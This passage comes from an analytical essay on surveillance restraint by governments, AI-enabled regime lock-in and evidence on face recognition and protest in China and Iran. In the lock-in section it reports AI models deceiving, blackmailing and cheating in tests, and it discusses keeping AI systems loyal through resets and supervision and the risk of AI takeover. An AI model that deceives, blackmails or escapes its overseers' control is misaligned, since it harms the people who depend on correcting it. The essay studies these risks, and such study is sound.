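| Iran, hijab law (authoritarian) | Officials enforcing the new law | Very strong | None visible | Strong: fear of unrest | Law paused, December 2024 | Pause held, but camera enforcement continued |
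| Russia, metro cameras (authoritarian) | Nobody | Weak | None visible | None known | Use expanded | Not applicable |
| China, Xinjiang (authoritarian) | Nobody | Suppressed at home, strong abroad | Foreign sanctions | None known | Surveillance continued | Not applicable |

Public pressure fits the outcomes best. In all five cases of restraint, the measure would have affected a large part of the population, and people knew about it. In Moscow and Xinjiang, the burden fell mainly on people who were few or easy to silence. The Moscow cameras scan everyone, so the number of people who feel the burden seems to matter more than the number covered. It also helps if the measure depends on the public's cooperation, as Singapore's did, or on workers such as Kazan's bus conductors.

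Commercial pressure was important in Russia, but it is hard to find in Singapore or Iran. In Kazakhstan, foreign companies made the certificate much less useful, which may matter more for what happens next than it did for the first retreat. So commercial pressure can help, but governments often restrain themselves without it.

The versions of the elite explanation that seemed most promising in China and the Soviet Union fit these cases worst. None of the five governments appears to have acted mainly to control local officials or out of fear of its own security services. In Russia and Iran, though, leaders disagreed about the measure, and its opponents could point to public anger. Public pressure may therefore work more easily when the leadership is divided.

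Having a subordinate to blame helped in Russia, as it did in Zhengzhou and Suzhou, but it is not necessary. In Singapore a senior minister admitted the mistake, and in Kazakhstan the president took responsibility for the interception. The governments that backed down seem to have needed a way to do so without appearing weak. Kazakhstan called its interception a test, Russia praised its dialogue with the public, and Iran left the law on hold without repealing it. Chinese officials have no such way to retreat in Xinjiang because they have praised the campaign there for years.

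A measure's value against opponents seems to affect how long restraint lasts more than whether it happens. Kazakhstan's certificate and Serbia's face recognition bill would both have helped the security services, and both governments tried again within a year and a half. Russia's vaccine codes and Singapore's contact-tracing data were much less useful against opponents, and neither government is known to have reversed its decision. But both were pandemic measures, so the restraint may have lasted because the emergency ended.

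These cases suggest that restraint is most likely when a measure noticeably burdens many people and the leadership can back down without embarrassment. It is most likely to last when the measure does little to find or stop opponents. None of these conditions guarantees restraint.

### How much seven cases can support

With only seven cases, a cause could match every outcome by coincidence. If each possible cause were, by chance, equally likely to be present or absent in each case, a particular cause would match all seven outcomes about once in 128 attempts. Someone who considered twenty unrelated causes would have about a one in seven chance of finding at least one perfect match. The conditions above come from these same cases, so they need testing on others.

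The causes also overlap, because measures that annoy many people tend to cost businesses money too. In Russia the airlines' complaints, the hostile comments and the quarrel in the cabinet all came within about a month. Nobody outside the leadership can say whether Putin would have dropped the bills if only one of these had happened. Better evidence would come from a country where a surveillance measure was unpopular but cost businesses little, or was popular but cost them a lot.

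The choice of cases may also make public pressure look more important than it is. Plans become widely known partly because people object to them, so cases that attract journalists and campaigners are likely to involve public anger. A government that quietly cancels a camera contract to save money may leave almost no trace. A leader who limits the security police because he fears them has even more reason to hide it, as Soviet leaders hid their limits on KGB recruitment.

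## The argument that AI could make a regime permanent, step by step

The cases of restraint matter for lock-in only if a permanent regime would need the kinds of surveillance that governments have given up. Nobody has built a permanent regime, so the argument that one is possible rests on reasoning about future technology. Some steps in that argument depend on watching people, while others have more to do with storing goals, controlling AI systems and defeating rival states.

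### What it means to lock in the future

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed version of the argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper defines a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if people could not have known its long-run outcome beforehand and the range of likely outcomes is much smaller afterwards. Both human extinction and a permanent guarantee of human rights would count, so lock-in can be good or bad.

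The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in differently in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. The two definitions can give different results when somebody could make a change but never will. Suppose a ruling council puts an AI system in charge of the army and keeps a password that switches it off. The council admits only fanatics, so there is almost no chance that anyone will use the password. On Ord's definition it is unclear whether this regime is locked in, since the council could end it in a minute. Finnveden and colleagues would say it is locked in, because the outcome is no longer in much doubt.

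They prefer to talk about probability because it is often hard to say whose options should count, especially once people have designed AI systems to oppose certain changes. They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current opinions permanently from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and is still willing to listen.

If an autocrat could give up surveillance at any time, lock-in under this definition depends on how likely the autocrat is to do so. The cases of restraint are evidence of how likely that is.

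### How a regime could keep its goals for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say little about how likely such institutions are, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to build them.

The institution first has to preserve its goals. Past rulers could leave written instructions, but their successors reinterpreted them. We cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. With AGI, an institution could store a mind that had studied its founders' wishes in detail and could apply them to new cases. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill's summary of a later paper, compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton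 to rule on the US Constitution.

Digital storage can keep such a mind intact through error correction. The simplest form is to keep several copies and use the value most of them share. Suppose each copy of a number has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in a year. The chance that most copies are damaged is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread its copies around the world and replace any that it lost.

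An institution that preserves its goals still needs someone to carry them out, and human officials have ambitions of their own. AGI systems could do the work instead if they really pursued the institution's goals. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this in advanced AI, which is known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution trying to lock itself in would face a fairly easy version of the problem, for three reasons. It would need only human-level AI, it could use slow and expensive checks because nobody could compete with it, and the AI's values would only have to be close to those of its makers.

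There is some evidence that even this may be hard. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests and training, and that making them is more like growing something than building it.

An AI system that starts out loyal might also change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to a version that has passed its tests, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For important decisions, the institution could start many fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently, and take a vote. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could ban it. In the extreme, it could stop philosophy, or all technological progress, so that no new questions came up.

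Finally, the institution must survive natural disasters and enemies. This step assumes the institution already has unchallenged military and economic power over the world. A volcanic eruption that darkened the sky for years would kill crops, but AI systems could keep running on nuclear power. The institution would also have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or settling parts of space it did not control.

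In principle, the institution could replace the population with loyal AI systems. In a less extreme design, one AI watches each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting computing power roughly equal to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person would cost $87,600 a year, and watching China's 1.4 billion people would cost about $123 trillion, more than the world produced that year. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $2,400 per person per year after two decades. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution would need far less surveillance than this.

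They regard preserving the goals and preventing disruption as well established, and the control of AI systems as less certain. But they think that if people cannot learn to control AI, the more likely result is an AI takeover. So failing to control AI would stop a human dictator, but people might still not be free.

### What brought regimes down in the past

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the reasons states have changed or fallen may not apply in future. They discuss four of these reasons.

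Foreign intervention is one way regimes end. Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign threats, but Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it.

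Others are less sure that this source of change would go away. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length on how AI might reshape the future, calls competition between societies the factor that technology seems least likely to remove. He thinks it might still end if the first country to develop AI that automates research gained a lead worth several centuries of progress, if the major powers divided up territory and agreed to leave each other alone, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody bothered to invade. MacAskill likewise suggests that star systems might be easy to hold indefinitely.

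A second source of change is that leaders age and die, and a successor may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is the main weakness of totalitarian regimes, which demand the population's complete submission to the state. In a 2005 preview of a book chapter on Econlib, he noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping relaxed controls after Mao's death. Caplan also argued that a totalitarian state falls behind its rivals if it shuts out the world, but if it lets its future leaders see richer and freer countries, they may lose faith in the system.

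AGI might remove this problem by leading to treatments for ageing, or by itself becoming a ruler that never dies. How much ending ageing would matter is disputed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which it would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. We would expect such a small gain if coups and revolts remove most dictators before old age does. If AI also prevented coups and revolts, ageing would be one of the few remaining threats to a dictator's rule, and curing it would matter much more.

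A third source is new technology and new ways of organising society. Farming led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Such shocks would stop once people had invented every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues think these shocks could stop mattering earlier, if one group were so powerful that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

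The last is rebellion from within. The army or security police may launch a coup or stand aside while somebody else does, or the population may win even though the regime's supporters stay loyal. If AI systems replaced those supporters, nobody inside the regime would be left to defect, and a popular revolt would face an overwhelmingly more powerful regime.

This list leaves out regimes that end because their own leaders change the rules or accept an election defeat. Such endings are common. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2010. Coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions ended more than 60 per cent of the dominant-party regimes that broke down, but a large minority ended without such force. Better weapons and cameras would not stop leaders who had decided to give way. A regime could guard against that only by keeping the values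 of its rulers, human or AI, from changing.

### Four tools for an autocrat

Finnveden and colleagues mostly start from an institution that already dominates the world, while Amodei is more concerned with how a government could use AI to gain and keep power in the coming years. He has in mind systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists the four uses of it that worry him most.

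Fully autonomous weapons could help make a regime permanent. Millions or billions of armed drones controlled by AI could defeat any army, and could also follow every citizen around. A regime with such weapons would need fewer soldiers, who might refuse orders.

AI surveillance could go much further than matching faces. Amodei thinks powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the messages it found. It might then list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly, and the police could deal with disloyal groups before they grew.

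He also fears propaganda from AI systems that get to know a person over years. Some people already form intense attachments to chatbots, and Amodei expects much stronger systems to be capable of brainwashing many or most people. The last tool is strategic advice from an AI he calls a "virtual Bismarck", which could plan a government's diplomacy, wars and economic policy, and work out how best to use the other three tools.

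Amodei considers several objections. Nuclear weapons might deter a conqueror, but he worries that AI could locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall gradually to surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment to threaten retaliation. Other countries could build defences, but he thinks these would need comparably powerful AI, and the leader might pull further ahead because each generation of AI helps build the next.

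Even a balance between the great powers would not reassure Amodei, because each could still repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own. On this view, a permanent dictatorship could exist in part of the world without conquering the rest, which weakens the requirement that makes lock-in seem most remote. But such a regime would still have foreign rivals, and Amodei does not show that it could survive them for a thousand years.

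He thinks China's Communist Party has the clearest path to this outcome, and calls for a ban on selling it advanced chips and the tools to make them. That ban would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But he also includes AI companies among the threats and warns that democratic governments could turn these tools on their own people. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he says he is not claiming any of this is likely.

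### Putting numbers on it

A few writers have tried to estimate how likely a permanent regime is. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines stable totalitarianism as a totalitarian regime that lasts many millennia or for ever. For this to ruin the future, a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or a substantial part of the world, and then entrench itself by removing the forces that could end it.

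Emergence is the easy step, because about half the world's countries are already autocracies. A regime could achieve domination through conquest, or through control of a great power or a future world government. Entrenchment would require it to overcome foreign competition, internal resistance and the succession problem together, which no regime has come close to doing.

The organisation's rough calculation covers about the next hundred years and divides the problem slightly differently.

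| What has to happen | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible | 25% |
| A leader or group tries to use it | 25% |
| They gain a decisive advantage over rivals and succeed | 5% |
| All of these | 0.3% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125, or about one in 320. 80,000 Hours stresses how uncertain each number is. The last factor, 0.05, is low partly because the organisation expects the rest of the world to resist. A would-be permanent ruler would also have to solve technical problems and head off future social and technical changes.

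The result depends heavily on these estimates. Raising the 5 per cent to 25 per cent gives 1.6 per cent, and also raising the chance that the technology arrives to 75 per cent gives 4.7 per cent. The original 25 per cent for the technology may well be too low. According to Forethought, MacAskill thinks there is a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid AI progress, will start within ten years. An intelligence explosion would not guarantee the means to entrench a regime, but MacAskill expects many of those means to follow quickly.

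In an older estimate, published on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 0.5 per cent a century, close to the 0.3 per cent from 80,000 Hours. The similarity means little, because the 80,000 Hours figure also covers a dictator who entrenches himself in a single large country.

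Caplan's conditional estimates are more informative because they show what he thinks the danger depends on. His 5 per cent estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. He was thinking of genetic screening for personality, which a state might use to breed obedient citizens and successors. If screening became cheap, he put the risk at 10 per cent under extensive government regulation and 3 per cent if parents could choose freely. He wrote long before current AI systems, which could give a regime another way to solve the succession problem.

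Karnofsky also gives a general reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. A society without lock-in could fall into it in any year, while a locked-in society may never get out. If the chance were only 0.1 per cent a year, the probability of lock-in within a thousand years would be 63 per cent. This argument holds only if lock-in is irreversible and the yearly chance never drops to almost nothing. It also applies to lock-in by anyone, so a stable democracy would count.

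### How durable a permanent regime would have to be

If a regime has the same chance p of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and its average life is 1/p years. A regime with a 5 per cent yearly chance of collapse lasts 20 years on average. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ must equal one half, so p must be about 0.07 per cent, which is some 70 times lower than 5 per cent.

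| Yearly chance of collapse | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 8 years | About 1 in a million | Practically zero |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 2% (monarchies) | 50 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.07% | 1,400 years | 93% | About 50% |

The rates for military regimes and monarchies come from Geddes and colleagues, whose data cover 280 autocratic regimes and 4,587 country-years. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. By this definition, Egypt's regime continued when an officer from Anwar Sadat's inner circle succeeded him, but Iran's ended when clerics replaced the Shah, although the country stayed autocratic.

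In these data the median regime lasted 14 years, which implies a yearly chance of collapse of just under 5 per cent. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, that figure would have to be 0.07 per cent. If all 280 regimes had faced that risk, we would expect only about three collapses in the 65 years. Even the monarchies, the most durable type, collapsed at nearly 30 times the 0.07 per cent rate.

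Autocracies seem to have become more durable since. According to Democracy Digest, the analysts Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, two of whom worked on the earlier data, found that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since 2000. If "typical" means the median, the yearly chance of collapse fell from about 6.7 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, which is still some 40 times too high. These figures don't show whether digital surveillance caused the change.

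A country can also remain under dictatorship while one regime replaces another. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the breakdowns led to a new autocracy. By one common measure, the median unbroken period without democracy was 28 years, twice as long as the median regime lasted. This may feel permanent to the people living there, but only a regime that stays in power can lock in particular rulers or values.

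Lock-in requires every cause of collapse to become extremely rare and stay rare, so removing only some of them is not enough. Suppose a regime's 5 per cent yearly risk of collapse consists of 2 points from coups, 1 from foreign war, 1 from popular revolt and 1 from failed successions. If AI eliminated every risk except popular revolt, the regime would last 100 years on average instead of 20, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about one in 23,000.

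Historical rates of regime collapse show how much AI would have to lower the risk, but not whether it will. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI reduces a regime's yearly risk of collapse to 0.07 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that the risk stays at 5 per cent. The regime then has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and nearly all of that comes from the case in which AI lowers the risk. So the collapse of every past empire is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. The disagreement is about whether AI could remove all the old causes of collapse together.

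### Which steps depend on surveillance

Surveillance of the public has a limited place in the argument.

| What a permanent regime must do | Main means | Role of surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve its goals | Error correction, stored minds | None |
| Keep its AI systems loyal | Testing, resets, supervision | Of AI systems, not people |
| Defeat or outlast foreign rivals | Military and economic advantage | Some, to track rivals' technology |
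| Solve the succession problem | Longer lives or an AI ruler | Little |
| Control new technology and ideas | Bans, or overwhelming dominance | Some |
| Prevent coups | AI in place of human supporters, or close watch on elites | Large only if humans still hold key posts |
| Prevent popular revolt | Overwhelming force, early detection | Large |

The cases of restraint mainly concern popular revolt, because health codes, facial recognition and Iran's hijab cameras are all ways of monitoring the general public. The Soviet ban on recruiting party officials as KGB agents concerns coups. None of the cases bears on whether a regime could store its goals, control its AI systems or win a war. A dictator could, for example, accept strict privacy laws and still build an army of drones.

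A dominant regime might not need the surveillance that autocrats have given up, even to prevent revolt. Finnveden and colleagues think it could largely ignore what people said to one another if it kept them away from very destructive weapons and from territory beyond its reach. China ended its health codes and limited face scans in shops and housing compounds, but its police kept their watchlists and street cameras, which are more useful for finding opponents.

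Restraint would matter much more if it left people able to organise. Suppose AI removed every other danger to a regime, but the regime allowed enough privacy for a 0.5 per cent chance of a successful revolt each year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would be under 1 per cent. To have an even chance, it would have to keep the average yearly risk of revolt to about a seventh of that, through every change of leader and policy.

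Restraint could also affect whether anyone tries to entrench their rule, a step to which 80,000 Hours assigns a 25 per cent probability. Leaders who stop at some forms of control may be less likely to attempt total control, but this step requires only one of them to try. If ten governments had the technology, and each independently had a 3 per cent chance of ever using it to entrench itself, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 26 per cent.

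## Does AI surveillance keep autocrats in power?

Preventing popular revolt is the part of the lock-in argument that depends most on watching the public. Researchers can test this part because Chinese police have been buying face recognition for more than a decade and data on other governments' digital repression go back to 2000. The results suggest that the technology reduces protest somewhat, but it is much less clear whether it makes regimes last longer.

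### Face recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

The best evidence that AI surveillance works comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a paper by four economists, including David Yang, whose research on police contracts and commercial software came up earlier. They combined three sets of data. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world, which recorded 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. To track purchases, they searched nearly three million government contracts for those won by face recognition firms. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 of these. They measured innovation by counting the software that the firms registered with the industry ministry.

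Beraja and colleagues compared China's prefectures, usually a city and the counties around it, quarter by quarter and found that police bought more face recognition technology after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events than usual (one standard deviation), its police signed roughly 0.7 more face recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases barely rose before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI they hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

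A local boom could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A storm can keep a crowd at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that brings people out, but neither should affect police purchases except through unrest. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from combinations of 18 weather measurements and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way also led the police to buy more, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large as without the weather data.

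Showing that the purchases work is harder. The police buy most where there is most trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that tends to bring unrest, and found that the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more face recognition. If a spell of such weather added four events in a prefecture whose police own an average amount of the technology, it would add about three in one whose police own one standard deviation more.

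Face recognition and cameras together had a larger effect, cutting the reaction to the weather by at least half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which makes sense if officers cannot watch all the footage. Face recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies made no clear difference either, so the result is probably not just due to some local governments being richer or more modern.

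With the fullest set of controls, the estimated reduction is 28 per cent, but the margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 54 per cent. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were not close to random, so prefectures that bought more AI may differ from the others in ways nobody measured. Beraja and colleagues checked two possible differences, past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion, and neither explained the result.

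The data also cover only unrest that reached the news, and just a quarter of the events were protests. If police with better software break up a gathering before a reporter hears of it, the count falls even though people still tried to protest. That might satisfy a leadership that mainly wants quiet streets, but it would mean that surveillance shortens protests more than it prevents them. Beraja and colleagues argue that censorship is unlikely to explain their findings, because Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest and the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

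The contracts also changed the firms. Beraja and colleagues followed firms after their first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had each released about ten more software products than their earlier records would predict, an increase of 49 per cent. The extra products included both commercial and government software. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, and competitors without contracts did not seem to suffer.

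This creates a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases help firms improve it, and the improved AI helps police contain unrest. Beraja and colleagues argue that this loop could keep an autocracy both innovative and entrenched, but they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. The loop also depends on local governments being able to pay. The contracts in the study date from 2013 to 2019, before the property crash squeezed police budgets.

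### Protest under the cameras

If face recognition suppresses unrest, protests in China should have become rarer as the technology spread. The China Dissent Monitor, which the American democracy organisation Freedom House has run since June 2022, seemed for several years to show them becoming more common. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the monitor draws on news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, and uses machine learning to help collect its data.

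| Period | Dissent events recorded | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 5,343 | Up 44% |
| July to September 2025 | 1,392 | Up 45% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | Up 8% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | Down 45% |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | Down 33% |

Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2025) reported that by the third quarter of 2025 its count had risen year on year for six quarters in a row. Carrozza and colleagues, including the monitor's research lead, Kevin Slaten, had these rising counts in mind when they questioned digital control in China. The monitor's total for 2025 is more than half of GDELT's news-based total for seven earlier years combined, which suggests that the news misses most protests.

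The counts then fell, but the monitor's sources had changed too. On 12 February 2026 the cyberspace regulator ordered social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half between March and June compared with the year before the campaign. If the monitor had relied on Douyin alone and people had protested as often as before, its count would have fallen by half, slightly more than it actually did.

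So the drop is weak evidence that people in China protested less. The earlier rise has a similar problem, since a monitor that gets better at collecting posts will find more protests even if their number stays the same. One reason to believe the rise is that it continued after a similar censorship campaign at the start of 2024, which should have lowered the count. More protest also doesn't show that surveillance has no effect, because wages went unpaid and flats went unfinished as the property market collapsed, and protests might have increased faster without the cameras.

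Most of the protests the monitor records are also not the kind that AI surveillance would help to find. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 per cent of them, homeowners 27 per cent and rural residents 9 per cent. Some building workers threaten to jump from a roof unless their employer pays them. They want to be seen, and the police can identify them without software. Many of the protesters blame a developer, an employer or a county government, and Beijing has long tolerated complaints of that kind.

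Other protests start too suddenly for anyone to predict. Since the beginning of 2024, Freedom House has documented at least 28 cases in which one person's death or suffering led hundreds of people to protest, usually against local officials who had handled it badly. A large protest in Chongqing in June 2026 began over cruelty to an animal. Software that looks for dissidents would have found little beforehand, because most of the crowd had probably not been planning anything.

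### One hundred opponents in a million people

Even when real opponents exist, they are hard to find in a large population. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot free a regime from the calibration dilemma, in which it must choose between false positives and false negatives, partly because real opponents are so rare.

In a city of one million people with 100 real opponents, a system that is 99 per cent accurate on both opponents and everyone else would flag 99 of the opponents. It would also wrongly flag 1 per cent of everyone else, or 9,999 people, so only about one in a hundred people on its list would be an opponent. With only ten opponents, it would be about one in a thousand. If an investigator needed a day to look into each name, the list of 10,098 would occupy 46 officers for a year, almost all of it spent on people who had done nothing.

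Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". That is true if a system stays 99 per cent accurate, but accuracy need not stay at that level. The police could also check flagged people again using a different source. Suppose the first system looks at people's movements, the second reads their messages and the third examines their contacts. Each is 99 per cent accurate on both groups, and the police investigate only people flagged by all the checks so far.

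| Number of checks | Opponents still flagged | Others still flagged | Share of the list who are opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | About half |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% |

After three checks, the police have a list of 98 people and have missed only three opponents. This almost completely solves the dilemma, even though none of the systems is better than the one that did badly alone. The second and third systems also read the messages of only about 10,000 people, rather than a million.

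These figures assume that the checks make independent mistakes, but real checks would not. A labour lawyer might travel to strikes, exchange messages about protests and have many activist contacts, so all three systems would flag the lawyer for the same innocent reason. Suppose that a tenth of the 9,999 harmless people are like this and fail every check. Two checks would leave about 1,090 harmless people on the list, and only 8 per cent of the list would be opponents. A third check would raise that to 9 per cent, and further checks would add almost nothing.

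Systems trained on the same police records would share mistakes too. If officers have always treated the relatives of petitioners as suspects, every model trained on their files will tend to do the same. Opponents can also evade several checks at once. If 30 of the 100 leave their phones at home and talk only in person, reading more messages will not find them. So better AI can solve the problem only if it brings new evidence about a person, rather than just processing the old evidence faster. A system that can understand private conversations probably does.

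The backlash from false positives also depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the first check only decides whose messages a machine reads next, the 9,999 people wrongly flagged will never know. They have reason for resentment when an official turns them away or detains them, as happened with the health codes. Resentment matters less to a regime when people cannot express it, as in Xinjiang.

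Anastasopoulos and Lian's stronger argument is that people adapt to surveillance. Once the police rely on a signal, such as a keyword or a route through the city, people who want to avoid attention stop using that word or route. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The model then has to learn new slang and habits, which may have changed again by the time it does. More computing power shortens this delay but does not eliminate it.

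Yet evading surveillance makes it harder to organise. An organiser who cannot use a phone, post online or meet near a camera can recruit only people they meet in person. Surveillance can therefore weaken an opposition that it fails to find, so the number of opponents a system catches is a poor measure of how much it helps a regime. This may also explain why Chinese police keep buying systems with high error rates.

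Another problem with the arithmetic is that opponents are not a fixed group that a good enough system could find. Many of the people who gather after a death in police custody, or when a developer abandons a housing project, would have passed every loyalty check a week earlier, so even a perfect list of opponents at that time would not have included them.

### What frightened people reveal

The more a ruler represses people, the less the ruler knows about who is discontented and how badly, because frightened people stay silent. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in the 1990s. Researchers disagree about how AI affects this problem. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, suggest that new technology can ease it by showing rulers where discontent is growing, so that they can respond before it spreads. Anastasopoulos and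 Lian think AI can make it worse, because the models are trained on data from people who hide their views and officials who adjust the figures.

Fear can hide even a large change in public opinion. Suppose 30 per cent of a country opposes the government and four in five of these people pretend otherwise. A system that analyses what people say will find 6 per cent opposed. Now suppose opposition doubles to 60 per cent, but a crackdown frightens nine in ten opponents into silence. The system will still find 6 per cent, so the ruler will see a stable country even though most people now oppose the government.

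Scott Gehlbach and co-authors modelled the dilemma formally in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* When a regime is very repressive, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows how unpopular the ruler is. The ruler therefore risks either mobilising the security forces needlessly or holding them back when there is a real threat.

A simple calculation shows what information is worth to an autocrat. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious threat each year, mobilising costs 1, and being caught unprepared costs 10. With no warning of threats, the ruler should mobilise every year, because never mobilising would cost 2 a year on average. Now suppose the ruler has an alarm that catches 80 per cent of threats and sounds falsely in 20 per cent of years without one. Mobilising only when it sounds reduces the average cost to 0.72 a year, so the alarm is worth having despite its many mistakes.

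If fear and false reporting reduce the share of threats the system catches to 50 per cent, its alarm becomes worthless. Even without an alarm, the chance of a threat is still 13.5 per cent. The expected loss from holding back is then 1.35, so the ruler should mobilise anyway. Anastasopoulos and Lian worry that a ruler who overestimates the system will hold back, and they note that the firms selling these systems tend to overstate their reliability.

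The value of AI to a frightened ruler therefore depends on which data it uses. People's fear probably distorts what they say in public more than whom they meet, what they buy or what they write to a close friend, so the ruler would learn more from a system that reaches those data than from one that reads public posts. Such a system would also have an advantage over elections, because the ruler can keep its results secret. Gehlbach and co-authors find that elections with limited competition can ease the dilemma by revealing some discontent, but an election result reveals it to the opposition as well.

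If people believe that an algorithm sees everything, they censor themselves even when nobody is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking at them. The bluff requires few resources, but it fails when people see the system make obvious mistakes, as the bank depositors in Henan did when their codes turned red. Nobody knows how much obedience in China depends on the bluff, since people who believe it are unlikely to say so in a survey.

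### Iran in January 2026

Iran's use of cameras to enforce hijab rules gave people reason to think the state could identify them in the street. Millions still protested in January 2026, across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the protests as the largest since the 1979 revolution. The government put them down with live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. The exact death toll is uncertain but may have exceeded 30,000.

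A camera deters a protester only if being identified is likely to lead to punishment. Suppose the police can arrest and process 50,000 people. Each protester's chance of arrest is 50% if 100,000 people protest, but only 1% if five million do. Face recognition could still identify everyone in the crowd afterwards, and officials might dismiss people from jobs or universities over several years. But during the uprising, the regime would need security forces willing to shoot protesters.

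The uprising in Iran is evidence against the claim that cameras like Iran's could by themselves prevent a mass revolt. It does not test the strongest surveillance, because Iran's camera system was newer and narrower than China's and was aimed more at enforcing headscarf rules than at detecting secret organising. We also can't know how many smaller protests the cameras had prevented in the years before.

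It fits a pattern that Frantz and colleagues found across dictatorships, in which torture and political killings tended to increase when digital repression did. They suggest that better information makes violence less risky, because a regime can aim it at the people who matter and provoke less of the backlash that follows indiscriminate force. In Egypt the government installed software on dissidents' phones, used it to read their files and messages, and then arrested at least 33 opposition figures. The repression in Iran was far less selective, which may be how a regime behaves when targeted repression has already failed.

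### Digital repression and how long regimes last

Protest matters to autocrats partly because it can end their regimes, and it accounts for a larger share of regime collapses than it used to. Protests removed 16 per cent of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and 23 per cent of those that fell from 2001 to 2017. Over the same periods, the share removed by coups dropped from about a third to about 9 per cent. A tool that reduces protest might therefore help regimes survive, and Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression does.

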